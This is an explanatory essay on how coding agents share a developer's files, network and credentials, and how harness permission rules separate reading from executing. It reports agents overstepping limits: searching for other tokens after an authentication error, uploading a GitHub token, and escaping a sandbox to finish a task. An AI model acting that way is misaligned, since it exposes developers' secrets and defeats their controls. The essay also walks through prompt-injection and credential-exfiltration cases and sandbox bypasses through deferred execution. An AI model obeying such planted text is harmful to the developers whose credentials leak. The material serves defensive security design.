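# Should an AI coding agent's generated code share the agent's files, network and credentials? Separating reading from executing

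## How a coding agent acts on a computer, and whose access it uses

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by calling tools in a loop. It reads and edits source files, writes and runs programs, and uses the results to decide what to do next. Examples include Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, which a developer can start from a terminal on a laptop. Generated code means the programs and commands that an agent writes and then runs. What can that code access?

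A coding agent and the code it generates can usually reach whatever the developer can reach. In *Security boundaries in agentic architectures*, Ubl and Arora (2026) describe this as "today's default", in which the agent, its secrets, the filesystem and the generated code all share one security context, meaning one set of files, network destinations and credentials (passwords, keys or tokens that prove the right to use a service). Some agents ship with a sandbox, a boundary outside the model that limits what a running program can reach, but Ubl and Arora report that it is often off and that many developers work without one. They write for Vercel, which sells isolated machines for generated code, so they have a commercial interest in isolation. Still, their account of the default follows from how operating systems start programs.

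For example, a developer might ask an agent to fix a failing test in a repository, the folder that holds a project's code and history. The repository contains third-party packages, a build file with the commands that compile and test the project, and a file named .env with a database password. The developer's home folder, on the same laptop, contains a key to the company's cloud account. The job needs the source code, the packages and perhaps the database, but not the cloud key.

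### From a request to a running process

A language model on its own only produces text. The harness is the program around the model that does everything else, including carrying out the model's tool calls and controlling which ones may run. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes a cycle in which the harness sends the model a request, reads the reply, performs the actions specified in it, returns the results, and repeats until the work is done. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), which examines the source code of eleven harnesses, summarizes this as "agent = model + harness" and divides the harness into seven parts: the loop itself, the connection to the model, tools, memory, safety and permissions, coordination of sub-agents, and extensions.

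Some of those parts can be very small. Mini-SWE-Agent, the smallest harness that Barbaste and colleagues studied, is about 100 lines long. Its only tool is a shell, the operating system's command interpreter, and its only safety measures are caps on cost and steps. It scores in the same range as systems a thousand times its size on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. So a shell is almost all an agent needs to be useful, and nothing in the loop requires anyone to check what a command does.

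A tool call is the model's request to the harness for one action. Anthropic's *Bash tool*, the documentation for a tool that lets Claude models ask for shell commands, describes how a single call works. The harness sends the model the conversation and a list of available tools, and the model replies with a structured block that contains a command as text. The harness passes that text to a shell process it owns, and the shell starts whatever programs the command calls for. The harness then collects the output, including any error messages, and sends it to the model in the next request. The model either asks for another command or writes its answer. The model never runs anything itself. Joshi states this principle as "a request, not a decision", and counts the model and everything it reads as outside the trusted part of the system.

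One of Anthropic's examples uses three commands to install a package, write a short script to a file, and run the file. The request for the third command contains the file's name but none of the script's text.

Some tool calls don't go through a shell. In Joshi's model of a harness, the harness's own file tools can run inside the harness, while other tools run as child processes, which are programs started by another running program. Claude Code does both. According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, its Edit tool replaces one exact string in a file with another, after checking that the string appears exactly once or that the model has asked to replace every occurrence. The model supplies the path and the two strings, and Anthropic's code makes the edit. The Bash tool starts a separate process for each command, and what that process does depends on the command. NVIDIA describes agentic coding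 tools as performing "arbitrary code execution by design", which is a fair description of running shell commands but not of replacing a string.

In the failing-test job, the agent would probably use both, reading the test and the code under test with file tools and then requesting a shell command to run the test suite. The harness starts only the shell. The shell starts the build tool, which starts the test runner, which loads the project's packages, and any of those packages may start further programs.

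Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, sort AI programming tools into six levels, from autocomplete at level 0 to agents that set their own tasks at level 5. They identify two points where the kind of security risk changes. Up to level 2, the software only proposes text, and a person accepts or rejects it. At level 3, the first point, the agent also executes code, so a flaw can immediately affect the developer's machine or a build server. At level 4, the second, the person stops approving individual steps and reviews the finished result. The levels describe how a tool is used, so a developer can use the same product at level 2 in the morning and level 4 overnight.

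### What a child process inherits

On Linux, a new process begins as a near-copy of its parent. It receives copies of the parent's user and group IDs, according to Linux man-pages' *credentials(7)*, and normally keeps them when it loads a different program. Whenever a process tries to open a file, the kernel, the core of the operating system, compares these IDs with the file's permissions. The child also gets a copy of the parent's environment, a list of strings that by convention have the form "name=value" (Linux man-pages, *environ(7)*). Developers often keep tokens and passwords there. Claude Code itself starts with values from the shell in which the user launched it, according to Anthropic's documentation of environment variables.

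In the example, the developer's terminal, the harness, the shell, the test runner and the agent's script all run under the same user ID. If the developer can open the file with the cloud key, so can the script, because the kernel makes the same check for both. The operating system has no separate identity for the agent or for code the agent has just written. Network access is even less restricted. On a typical laptop, any process can open a connection to any address the machine can reach, which may include a company's internal services.

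The script still cannot read another user's private files or change settings reserved for an administrator, because the developer's account cannot do so either. A harness can also change what the script inherits by default. Codex CLI, for example, has a setting that filters which environment variables its child processes receive. Daniel Vaughan, who wrote a practitioner's guide to the setting, *Codex CLI Shell Environment Policy* (2026), believes most developers leave it alone without knowing what it does.

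Filtering environment variables still leaves both secrets in the example exposed, because they are stored in files that a process with the developer's user ID can open. Hiding the files as well takes more work. Joshi, who built a desktop harness called Crewroom, made it a design rule that the places where logins are stored should be hidden from every tool, but reports that Crewroom does not yet meet the rule.

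The default survives because it is useful. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says that Claude Code has access to the user's filesystem, shell and network, and that without that access "coding agents have limited usefulness". In the failing-test job, for example, the agent cannot tell whether its fix works unless it runs the test, which may mean downloading a package or connecting to the database. How much of the developer's access this requires is an open question.

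### Older names for the problem

Ambient authority is access a program has merely because of the account it runs under, without requesting it. The agent's script, for example, has the cloud key this way, although nobody decided that a script for fixing a test should have it.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles for systems that guard stored information. One of them, least privilege, is that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The paper's main reason is that this limits the damage from an accident or error, which holds even when there is no attacker. By this standard, the script should have access to the repository and whatever else the test needs, but not to a cloud key.

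Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation holds that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". They concluded that the system therefore needs a foolproof way of identifying the source of every request. A laptop checks each time a process opens a file, but it identifies the source only as the account, which the developer, agent and script share. The harness can distinguish the agent's requests from the developer's because the agent's arrive as tool calls. But once the harness has started an ordinary process, it is not involved in that process's file accesses and network connections.

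The better arrangement is what the same paper calls confinement, which means letting a "borrowed program" use data while ensuring that it cannot release the information. Generated code is not borrowed in quite that sense, but the same requirement applies. The test may need the database password to connect, but it should not be able to send the password anywhere else.

Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, judged that least privilege had become standard security practice while complete mediation had "failed to thrive". Coding agents fall short on both. Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted access to be denied by default, and Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture*, argue that coding agents routinely invert this. Once installed, an agent has access to the user's files, credentials and network, and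 it treats text from repositories and issue trackers as harmless.

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) helps explain why text matters by recalling an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler there had special permission to write in its own system directory so that it could keep usage statistics. It also let users name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave it the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing data was lost.

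A confused deputy is a program that uses its legitimate access on behalf of someone who lacks that access. Hardy blamed the compiler's "authority stemming from two sources", its licence and its user, with no way to state which one it was acting on. Checking file names would not have helped much, because some users had good reason to write in that directory and the billing file was not the only sensitive thing in it. Tymshare's rules for opening a file eventually grew to fourteen "and"s and "or"s. Hardy preferred capabilities, tokens that both name a file and carry permission to use it, so that a user could give the compiler only access the user already had. Hardy also observed that the compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when someone added the licence. Similarly, a script that searches every folder it can open for a missing setting is harmless on an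 empty machine but much less so on a laptop with a cloud key.

Hegelich and colleagues apply the analogy to coding agents, whose two masters are the person who installed the agent and whichever outside text the agent last retrieved. The agent is, if anything, a worse deputy. Hardy's user typed a file name into a slot meant for file names, whereas a model receives the developer's request, the source code and the error logs all as text and has to infer which parts are instructions. Prompt injection exploits this by putting text in material the agent reads that the model follows as if it were the user's instruction. Greshake and colleagues, whom Hegelich and colleagues quote, wrote in 2023 that applications built on language models "blur the line between data and instructions".

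Ubl and Arora give the example of an agent that reads a log file while debugging a billing service. Along with genuine errors, the log includes a planted comment, disguised as a notice from operations staff, that contains a request for a connectivity check. The check would send the developer's private login key and cloud credentials to an outside server. If the model complies, the generated code runs under the developer's account, even though whoever planted the comment has no account on the machine.

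### Three sources of harm

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four threats: honest mistakes, overeager behaviour, prompt injection, and a misaligned model that pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see the last of these in practice. When the concern is access, misalignment and overeager behaviour can count as one threat, a model that goes beyond the request, because the script reaches the same files whatever the motive. Packages belong on the list alongside prompt injection, since an outsider can also do harm through a package without persuading the model.

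The most ordinary of these is a simple mistake. Anthropic's example of a misjudged "blast radius" is an agent that assumes a shared resource is disposable. In the failing-test job, the agent might assume that the password in the .env file opens a test database, and wipe the tables to get a clean run. If colleagues also use that database, they lose their data.

Going beyond the request is harder to catch because each step looks like sensible problem-solving. Anthropic's incident log includes an agent that hit an authentication error partway through a task and, without asking, began searching environment variables and configuration files for other tokens. Another agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster. The same could happen with the failing test. If the database rejects the password, the agent might look for another credential and find the cloud key. Better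 models may not fix this. Anthropic writes in its account of containment that more capable models make fewer errors but are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, and that Claude models have "helpfully" escaped a sandbox to finish a task.

Outsiders can attack through a coding agent in several ways. They can put instructions for the model in a README. They can also publish a malicious package, which runs with the developer's user ID when it is installed or when a test loads it. Developers took the risk of installing malicious packages long before agents existed, several times a week by Anthropic's estimate, but an agent that installs packages unprompted gives them fewer chances to review what is installed. Project settings can also be exploited. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports that a freshly cloned repository could run code before the user had agreed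 to trust the folder, and it fixed the flaws. Vaughan describes a related flaw in Codex CLI that let a repository's .env file redirect the tool to an attacker's configuration. Check Point researchers disclosed it in December 2025, and version 0.23.0 fixed it.

These categories can overlap. In February 2026, in a controlled exercise, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prepared prompt into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine setup work, but in the middle was an instruction to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The outsider's text had arrived as the user's own request, so the model had little reason to treat it as suspect, and the credentials were in a file that the employee's account could open.

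## How reading a file and running a command differ in risk

Coding agents commonly let the model read project files without asking, but require some kind of check before it runs shell commands. According to Anthropic, Claude Code at launch allowed reads and required approval for writes, shell commands and network access. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists several modes for the current version. In Manual mode, only reads run without a prompt. In auto mode, a second model reviews actions in place of the user. It reviews most shell commands, but not reads or most edits inside the project folder. According to OpenAI, Codex CLI has a read-only mode in which the agent can inspect files but needs approval to edit them or run commands. The designers of these products handle edits differently, but they all treat reading files as safer than running commands.

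The argument for this is mostly about what anyone can know before the action happens.

### What a request reveals in advance

The model's request to read a file contains the file's path, and the harness's own code opens the file and returns the text the same way every time. A request to edit contains the path, the old text and the new text, so a reviewer can see the whole change before it happens. A shell command only names a program to start. The program's behavior depends on its code, any other programs it starts, and the files it finds in the workspace, and the request need not contain any of these.

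In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) use make, a common build tool, to illustrate the problem. A user asks an agent to remove old build output and recompile the project, and the agent proposes "make clean" followed by "make". The project's Makefile defines what "clean" does. In one workspace, it deletes a folder of build output, which the second command then regenerates. In another, it deletes the source code and the hidden folder that stores the project's history. The agent proposes the same commands in both workspaces, so a reviewer who sees only the commands cannot tell the safe case from the destructive one.

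Reading the Makefile first would work here, but a Makefile can call a script, which can call another script or a compiled program. Wu and colleagues built test tasks with the harmful step hidden in each of these places, and a reviewer can't simply read a compiled program. When a command installs a package, the code may not be on the machine yet. Automating the review would make it less tedious, but no procedure can determine what every possible program will do when it runs.

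The harness also gets little information about what a command does once it has started, as NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* points out. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) reproduces the shell tool description that one harness gives its model. The description lists the side effects as "anything the command does", with network calls and package installs among the examples. That harness records what the model has read through the file tool, but not which files a shell command touched. The description recommends checking with version control afterwards.

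If neither the request nor the harness limits what a command does, only its security context can.

Checking a file's path is not enough to make reading it safe, because the path can be a link to a different file. Commey (2026), in *Names Are Not Objects*, gives the example of a file called config.txt that links to .env. A check on the name would pass, and the read would return the password. Edits have the same weakness. Security researchers at Wiz reported in July 2026 that six coding assistants could write through such a link to a file in the user's home folder, while the approval dialog showed only the link's name.

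A harness can close this gap for files by following the link before it checks the path, then confirming that the file it opened is the one it approved. Commey's prototype does both when it reads a file. Nothing similar works for an interpreter such as Python, which will run whatever program it receives. Commey concludes that no check on the arguments can make an interpreter safe.

### Reading, writing, executing and sending compared

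Sending data is worth separating from execution because its effects occur on a computer the developer may not control, even though an agent often sends data by running a command.

| Action | What the request reveals | What it can change | Whether the user can undo it | What a check can verify beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file | The path | Nothing on disk, but the contents enter the model's context | Nothing on disk needs undoing, but nobody can recall contents that have left the machine | Which file the path leads to, and whether the rules allow it |
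| Write or edit a file | The path and the new text | One file | Usually, if a copy exists and no program has used the new version | The target and the exact change, but not what other programs will do with it |
| Execute a command | The command's text | Anything in the security context | Local changes only, and only if a snapshot covers them | The program's name and arguments, but not the behaviour of all the code it runs |
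| Send data | The destination, and the content if the harness itself makes the request | Who holds the data, and the state of the receiving service | Generally not | The destination and any recognizable secrets, but not disguised ones |

Differences in reversibility already affect how harnesses work. In Joshi's harness, read-only calls may start before the model has finished its reply, while writes have to wait. If the connection drops and the harness discards the reply, an early read has wasted some time but hasn't changed the project. Claude Code saves snapshots of files so that a user can rewind a session. According to Anthropic, this covers edits made with the file tools but not changes made by shell commands. In the make example, rewinding would not restore the deleted source code, and neither would local version control, because the command also deleted the history. The developer would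 need a copy stored somewhere else.

A snapshot of the whole workspace would solve that problem, but it would not help with data that has already left the machine. For this reason, Wu and colleagues' system, which runs each command in a snapshot before deciding whether to keep the result, turns off outbound network access inside the snapshot.

Checks on outgoing data can also miss disguised secrets. Commey's prototype scans requests for patterns that resemble keys and refuses any that match, but it let through two of the 74 attacks in his test suite. Both sent a secret to an approved destination, one by encoding it and the other by splitting it across two requests. A stricter scanner might catch these two, but an attacker could disguise a short string in many other ways.

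### Why reading is not harmless

The read tool doesn't change the disk, but it puts the file's contents into the model's context. Claude and OpenAI's hosted models run on a provider's servers, so the harness sends the file's text there with the next request. Commey therefore counts traffic to the model as an exit that the policy has to allow. If the agent reads the .env file in the failing-test job, the database password leaves the laptop. This is much less serious than publishing the password, and running the model on the developer's own machine would avoid it, but it goes beyond what most people mean by "read-only".

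According to Anthropic, Claude Code's read tool in Manual mode requires approval by default to open files outside the working folder, but not files inside it. So the agent would need permission to read the cloud key in the home folder, but not the .env file in the repository, unless the developer adds a rule.

Reading also affects what the agent does next, because a file can contain instructions that the model follows, as the log file example showed. Conventional screening does little to prevent this. Anthropic points out that a README can pass every malware check and still carry instructions into the model's context, because it contains no malicious program to find. Even when the harness does exactly what the read request specified, the returned text becomes input to the model's next decision, which might be to run a command.

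To leak a file, an agent must be able to both read it and send its contents out. In the exercise in which Claude sent an employee's cloud credentials to an outside address, the attack needed a network connection as well as access to the file. A connection to an approved destination can be enough. An outside party reported that instructions hidden in a file could make Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work, read other files and upload them to an attacker's account through Anthropic's own service, which the network rules had to allow. Anthropic fixed this by rejecting requests that carry anyone else's key.

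It is hard to assign a fixed risk to reading a file, because the risk depends on whether the agent can send the contents over the network. NVIDIA lists blocking network access and writes outside the workspace as mandatory, but blocking reads outside the workspace only as recommended. That ranking seems right if the network block works. If it fails, the agent can leak any file it can read.

Restricting the read tool leaves other routes to the same file. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) finds that file limits in several agents apply to a tool rather than to a process, so a shell command bypasses them. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026) studies a project in which the compiler needs some source files that the agent should not see. It lists fifteen ways the contents could still reach the agent, including through build steps and compiler features that the rules have to allow. A rule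 against reading .env can therefore stop a model from opening the file by accident or out of habit, but it does not stop the test suite from loading the file and printing the password in an error message, which the harness would then return to the model.

### Writing now, running later

Deferred execution means writing a file that another program will run later. The write looks harmless at the time, but that program may have much more access than the agent had.

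Many files on a developer's machine work this way. A terminal runs its startup file whenever someone opens a new window. Editors can run tasks from a project's settings, and version control tools can run scripts before each commit. Commey's test suite includes eight attacks in which the agent leaves a file for some other tool. All eight succeeded when the agent was limited to a list of permitted tools, and adding a sandbox around its commands stopped none of them, because the sandbox didn't affect what happened after the session. Only three of the tests ran the planted file. For the other five, which involved editors or other agents, Commey checked that the harmful content was where the tool would look for it.

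The company Pillar Security reported in July 2026 that sandboxed agents could write files that trusted programs outside the sandbox would later run, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*. Cursor and OpenAI released fixes, while Google left two findings in its Antigravity editor unpatched because it considered them hard to exploit.

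In Commey's tests, adding a command sandbox to the list of permitted tools reduced successful attacks from 66 to 56, and the ones it stopped included attempts to write outside the workspace and open network connections. Pillar's researchers therefore went too far in arguing that an agent was never sandboxed at all if it can write what other systems will later take as input. But their argument does identify a real limit, since a sandbox around the agent's commands cannot control files after the agent has finished with them.

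The usual response is to protect the files that other tools are known to run or take instructions from. Claude Code keeps a list of them, which includes shell startup files, editor settings and its own configuration. Anthropic says that most modes do not approve writes to these files automatically, and that an ordinary permission rule cannot override this. OpenAI says that Codex also protects certain paths inside folders the agent can otherwise write to. NVIDIA wants a stricter rule for agent configuration files. The agent could not change them even with the user's approval, so the user would have to edit them by hand.

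Such lists are worthwhile, but they can't cover the files that matter most in ordinary work, because a coding agent's job is to write code that someone will run. In the failing-test job, the agent edits the source code and perhaps the test itself. The developer, colleagues and the company's build server will then run both, possibly with credentials that the agent never had. Commey concedes that no rule can deal with a changed test or Makefile, and that only a review can judge the change. Unlike with a shell command, a reviewer can read all of an edit before anyone runs it. The developer can also rewind the edit before then.

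### Code that runs when a folder opens

A developer can trigger deferred execution just by opening a project to read it, because the editor or agent may look for settings in the folder and act on them.

Three of the flaws that outsiders reported in Claude Code between mid-2025 and January 2026 were of this kind. In the simplest case Anthropic describes, a developer downloads a repository to review a proposed change. The repository's settings define a hook, a command that the harness runs automatically at a certain point in a session. Claude Code loaded these settings at startup, before asking whether the user trusted the folder, so the hook could run before the user answered. Anthropic fixed all three flaws by making Claude Code wait for the answer before parsing or executing anything in the project's configuration.

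Attackers have used the same route on a larger scale. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a May 2026 attack that compromised about 323 packages in npm, the main JavaScript package registry. The attack left behind settings that reran its code when an agent session started or an editor opened the folder, so removing the bad package would not have been enough to clean up a machine.

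Joshi generalizes the lesson into a rule that nothing in a folder should run or grant permissions until the user trusts that folder. His harness passed its tests for this. After the user agrees, however, the harness can detect changes to the hook settings but not to the scripts those settings start. An agent or a colleague could therefore alter what runs without triggering a new prompt.

A developer who is asked whether to trust a folder may need to look at its files first. A true read-only mode helps by letting the developer inspect the project with the agent before deciding. OpenAI says Codex may start in such a mode until the user trusts the folder. This only works if the program treats everything in the folder as text, including files meant for the program itself.

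### Three tiers of access

Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Code as Agent Harness*, a survey of how agents use code, propose a scheme with three tiers:

- **Read-only** covers browsing a repository, searching it, analysing code without running it, and examining logs.
- **Sandboxed edit** covers changing files, running tests and temporarily installing packages, all inside an isolated workspace.
- **Full access** covers network access, credentials, deployment, publishing packages, destructive file operations and changes to the project's history. A person must approve these actions, because their consequences can extend beyond the sandbox.

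The scheme puts test runs in the same tier as edits, although a test run executes code. The upper two tiers differ in whether an action's effects can reach beyond the agent's environment. This is better than simply dividing reading from executing, which would treat running a test in an empty sandbox the same as running a deployment script with production credentials.

Codex has a similar set of options. OpenAI's *Permissions* lists three built-in profiles: one that keeps commands read-only, one that permits writes in the workspace and temporary folders, and one that removes the local sandbox restrictions. OpenAI says the default mode for writing in the workspace also keeps the network off. The two schemes differ at the top level, where Fu and colleagues want a person to approve each kind of high-risk action, while Codex lifts the sandbox restrictions for everything the agent does.

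The table below applies the three tiers to the failing-test job.

| Step | Kind of action | Tier | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the test and the code it tests | Read | Read-only | The text may contain instructions for the model |
| Read the .env file | Read | Full access, because it contains a credential | The password enters the model's context |
| Edit the source code | Write | Sandboxed edit | The code will run later with other people's access |
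| Install a missing package | Execute, with a download | Sandboxed edit for the installation, full access for the download | The package may run its own code during installation |
| Run the test without the database | Execute | Sandboxed edit | The test can reach anything inside the sandbox |
| Run the test with the database | Execute and send | Full access | The test may change data that colleagues use |
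| Read the cloud key | Read | Full access | The job does not need the key at all |

Two of these steps fit the scheme badly. Reading the .env file belongs in the top tier only because of what the file contains, so a harness that sorts requests by tool would treat it like any other read. Installing a package falls into two tiers because Fu and colleagues put temporary installation in the middle one and network access in the top one, and installation usually requires a download. A local copy of the packages, or a connection that reaches only an approved registry, would mostly resolve the conflict.

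The middle tier also depends on the command running inside the sandbox. If the developer runs the same test directly on the laptop, the test has the developer's full access, whatever tier the harness assigned it. The tier only describes the access a command should have, and something outside the command has to enforce it.

The distinction between reading and executing is most useful for deciding where to put a control. When an agent reads or edits a file through the harness's own tools, checking the request can control which file it touches and what changes. When the agent runs a command, checking the request can at best reject some obviously bad ones, so dependable limits have to be placed on the process. The distinction is much less useful for ranking actions by danger. For example, reading the cloud key on a laptop with an open network connection is riskier than running an unknown test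 in a sandbox that contains only the repository.

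## How permission rules try to tell reading from executing

Many of the shell commands an agent requests only read. In the failing-test job, the agent might list a folder, search for a function's name and look at recent changes before it runs the test. Asking the developer about each of these commands would interrupt them constantly for little benefit, so many harnesses try to identify the harmless ones from their text, even though the text only names a program to start.

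Permission rules usually use an allowlist of commands that may run without approval and a denylist of commands that may not run at all. If a command is on neither list, the harness sends it for approval to the user or to a second model that reviews commands on the user's behalf.

### From a request to a decision

Claude Code has deny, ask and allow rules. According to Anthropic, it checks them in that order and the first match decides, even if a later rule is more specific. A developer who denies every command of a cloud provider's command-line tool can't then make an exception for listing files. Letting the most specific rule win would be more flexible, but with this order, an allow rule in another settings file can't cancel a deny rule.

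A command that matches no rule can still run without a prompt if it is on Claude Code's built-in list of read-only commands. The list includes programs that list folders, print files, search text and compare files, and read-only forms of git, the version control tool. Users can't edit the list, but they can add a rule that denies one of its commands or requires a prompt for it. Other commands trigger a prompt in Manual mode. In auto mode, which Anthropic has since made the default for interactive sessions, most of them go to the second model.

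In Manual mode, the search in the failing-test job would run immediately, but the test command would bring up a prompt. The user could approve the command once or save a rule that allows it. Claude Code stores the rule with the project and applies it in later sessions, so any command that begins with the saved words will run without a prompt, even if someone has since rewritten the tests.

The harness applies these rules regardless of the model's input or reasoning. Telling the model in the prompt never to publish changes may affect what it attempts, but it doesn't affect which actions Claude Code permits.

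### How one rule matches

Codex CLI's rules are short enough to read in full. This one, in the format that OpenAI's *Rules* documents, lets the agent check which files have changed:

```
prefix_rule(
    pattern = ["git", "status"],
    decision = "allow",
    match = ["git status --short"],
    not_match = ["git push", "git -C ../other status"],
)
```

Codex treats a requested command as a list of words and compares the first few with the pattern, in order. The example under "match" begins with "git" and "status", so the rule applies and the command runs without a prompt. The rule doesn't apply to "git push", which publishes changes, because the second word differs. The last example also requests a status report, but for another folder. The option that selects the folder comes where the pattern has "status", so the rule doesn't apply, although the command does much the same thing.

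The examples are optional tests that Codex checks when it loads the file, so a developer can find out that a pattern is too broad before the rule takes effect. Barbaste and colleagues call these tests a distinctive detail of Codex.

A rule can also require a prompt or forbid a command, and if several rules match, Codex applies the strictest. An "allow" rule lets the command run outside Codex's sandbox. A command without such a rule can still run inside the sandbox. Claude Code separates approval from sandboxing. Its permission mode determines whether the agent has to ask, and the sandbox, if the user has turned it on, limits what the command can reach.

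One line of shell can contain several commands, such as a status check followed by a deletion. If the line consists of plain words joined by the usual operators, Codex splits it and evaluates each command separately, so a rule that allows the status check doesn't also allow the deletion. If the line includes a variable, a wildcard, a redirection or a loop, Codex treats the whole script as a single request to start a shell, which that rule would not match. Claude Code also splits chained commands, and it runs the line without a prompt only if every part qualifies.

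### Where other harnesses draw the line

Gemini CLI's plan mode avoids interpreting commands. Barbaste and colleagues report that the model can see the full list of tools in this mode but can only call those that read, such as tools for opening and searching files. The user must approve a plan before the mode ends. It is much easier to guarantee that these tools only read than to guarantee the same of an arbitrary command, because the harness's own developers wrote them. The drawback is that the agent can't run the failing test to see how it fails.

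The study's four harnesses from model providers all now have a planning mode, but these modes don't all offer the same guarantee. In Claude Code's plan mode, the model can run shell commands to explore the project. By default, the second model reviews these commands. If that review isn't available, commands outside the read-only list require approval. Anthropic says neither check applies in a terminal session that the user started with the option to bypass permissions. A developer who chooses plan mode because it sounds read-only may be relying on a reviewer's judgment about each command.

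Mistral Vibe works more like Claude Code's Manual mode. It has a default set of commands for listing, printing or searching files, which it runs without asking. It first parses a command using the shell's grammar, then checks it against patterns for permitted commands, files and folders. Some patterns override the general setting. For example, the file-writing tool asks before changing an .env file even under a more permissive profile.

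OpenCode, an open-source harness, parses commands more thoroughly and asks the user less often. By default it allows almost everything inside the project. The exceptions are access to outside folders, reads of .env files, and signs that the agent is stuck in a loop. When the user answers a prompt with "always allow", OpenCode sets the scope of that approval by looking up the program in a dictionary of about 130 entries, generated by a language model, that lists how many words identify an action. For git it is two words, so approving one `git commit` covers later commits but not other git commands. OpenCode also resolves the paths in commands that manipulate files, to detect any that lead outside the project.

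OpenCode applies the last matching rule, so a later permission can override an earlier prohibition. This makes exceptions easy to write, but a reader has to go through the whole list to know what it forbids. In Claude Code, a reader can learn what is forbidden from the deny rules alone.

These designs differ in how they handle the command that runs the failing test. OpenCode runs it without asking and has no sandbox to limit the damage if the test does something unexpected. Codex's Auto preset also runs it without asking, according to OpenAI, but in a sandbox. Codex's stricter "untrusted" setting automatically runs only operations that it recognizes as safe reads. Claude Code in Manual mode and Mistral Vibe by default would ask first, and Gemini CLI in plan mode would not run the command.

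In the mode that accepts edits automatically, Claude Code also runs a few shell commands without asking, which create, copy, move or delete files inside the working folder. Although these commands do more than read, the harness can tell from their arguments which files they will affect, so it can check them much as it checks an edit. By this standard, a predictable deletion can be easier to approve than a test run, though a developer with no backup might still want to review the deletion first.

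### What the text of a command leaves out

Splitting chained commands is easy because the connecting operators are in the text. Recognizing a command that usually reads but sometimes does something else is harder.

Options can turn a program that reads files into one that changes them. For example, `find` can also delete the files it finds or run another program on each of them. Claude Code keeps `find` on its read-only list but, in Manual mode, asks for permission when one of those options is present. It also asks when such a command contains an unquoted wildcard, because the shell might replace the wildcard with a filename that looks like an option. Redirection can likewise make a harmless printing command write to a file, so Claude Code checks the destination as though the agent were editing that file.

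Some programs are wrappers that run other programs, for instance with a time limit or inside a project's development environment. Claude Code ignores a fixed set of these wrappers when it checks a command against its permission rules, so a rule allowing the test command still applies when the agent adds a time limit. The set doesn't include development-environment runners, and Anthropic warns that a rule allowing everything after such a runner's name permits any command. A rule allowing an interpreter such as Python is just as broad.

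Command names are also unreliable, because an alias can give a command another name and the same program may be available through several paths. Claude Code translates common aliases in PowerShell, the Windows shell, before it applies a rule. In Bash, it asks the user before running an otherwise read-only command that changes the list of folders the shell searches for programs, because a familiar name could then start a different program.

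Configuration is the least visible problem, because the text of a request is the same whether or not the settings are dangerous. A repository's settings can name a program for a version control tool to run, and a request for a status report may then start that program. Joshi mentions a cluster-management tool whose configuration can likewise name a program that runs even when the user only requests information.

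Joshi would let a version control status or history request run without asking for permission only if the command does not point the tool at another folder or configuration, change folders, or first create the tool's own data files. The folder and its parents must also not contain a bare repository (one stored without the usual working files) or a link to repository data that nobody has checked. To verify this last condition, the harness must inspect the disk as well as the command's text. Claude Code takes a narrower precaution, asking for permission when a command changes folders and then runs git, because git may execute scripts it finds there.

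Rules about files have similar gaps. Claude Code applies a rule against reading .env to its own file tools and to shell commands that it recognizes as opening a named file. The rule doesn't cover a search through the whole folder, which could print a password stored in .env without naming the file. Anthropic recommends a sandbox when a restriction has to apply to every process.

Specifying a command's arguments in more detail doesn't help much either. A developer might allow a download program only when the first argument is an address on one trusted site. This rule would fail to match legitimate requests that put an option first, and it could match a request that starts at the trusted site but is redirected elsewhere. Anthropic calls such patterns fragile and suggests blocking download programs, giving the agent a separate web tool that checks the domain, and adding a sandbox as a second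 safeguard.

### Reading strictly to approve and broadly to refuse

Joshi's design rule is that a harness should read a command in two ways. To approve a command, it needs a strict reading that interprets every character exactly as the shell will. To refuse one, it needs a broad reading that catches anything that might be dangerous, even if the interpretation is uncertain. A single reading can't do both jobs well, because uncertainty about a command should prevent approval but not refusal.

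Suppose the agent in the failing-test job asks to run a line that contains unusual quotation marks and the name of a deletion program. The strict reader can't fully parse the line, so the harness won't approve it automatically. The broad reader finds the name and applies any rule against deletion. Even if both readers miss the danger, the line goes to the user because nothing has approved it.

Joshi describes a harness whose developers wrote a reader to find the name of a command, then relied on it to approve commands as well. When the reader and the shell ended a word in different places, the shell could run something other than what the harness had approved. A review found this class of error. To catch similar errors, Joshi proposes tables of near misses, made by inserting control characters and unusual spaces at every word boundary of each approved command, none of which should run without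 asking the user.

The strict reader also needs a small grammar of permitted forms, so that any shell feature its developers overlooked leads to a permission prompt. A list of forbidden syntax would allow that feature by default.

These rules produce more prompts for odd but harmless commands, which is a problem if users start approving commands by habit. Joshi notes that a harness that asks about every redirection "trains people to click yes". The suggested compromise is to allow without a prompt a few redirections that can't write to an ordinary file, provided the harness parses each one exactly.

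Joshi's own harness, Crewroom, failed the rule when Joshi tested it, though only the verdict is public. It also failed a related requirement, that the harness check all prohibitions before it considers the permission mode or any request for approval. The argument for strict and broad readings is persuasive because a wrong approval usually does more harm than an unnecessary question. But it rests on reasoning and on errors found in one harness, and Joshi did not compare harnesses with and without the two readings.

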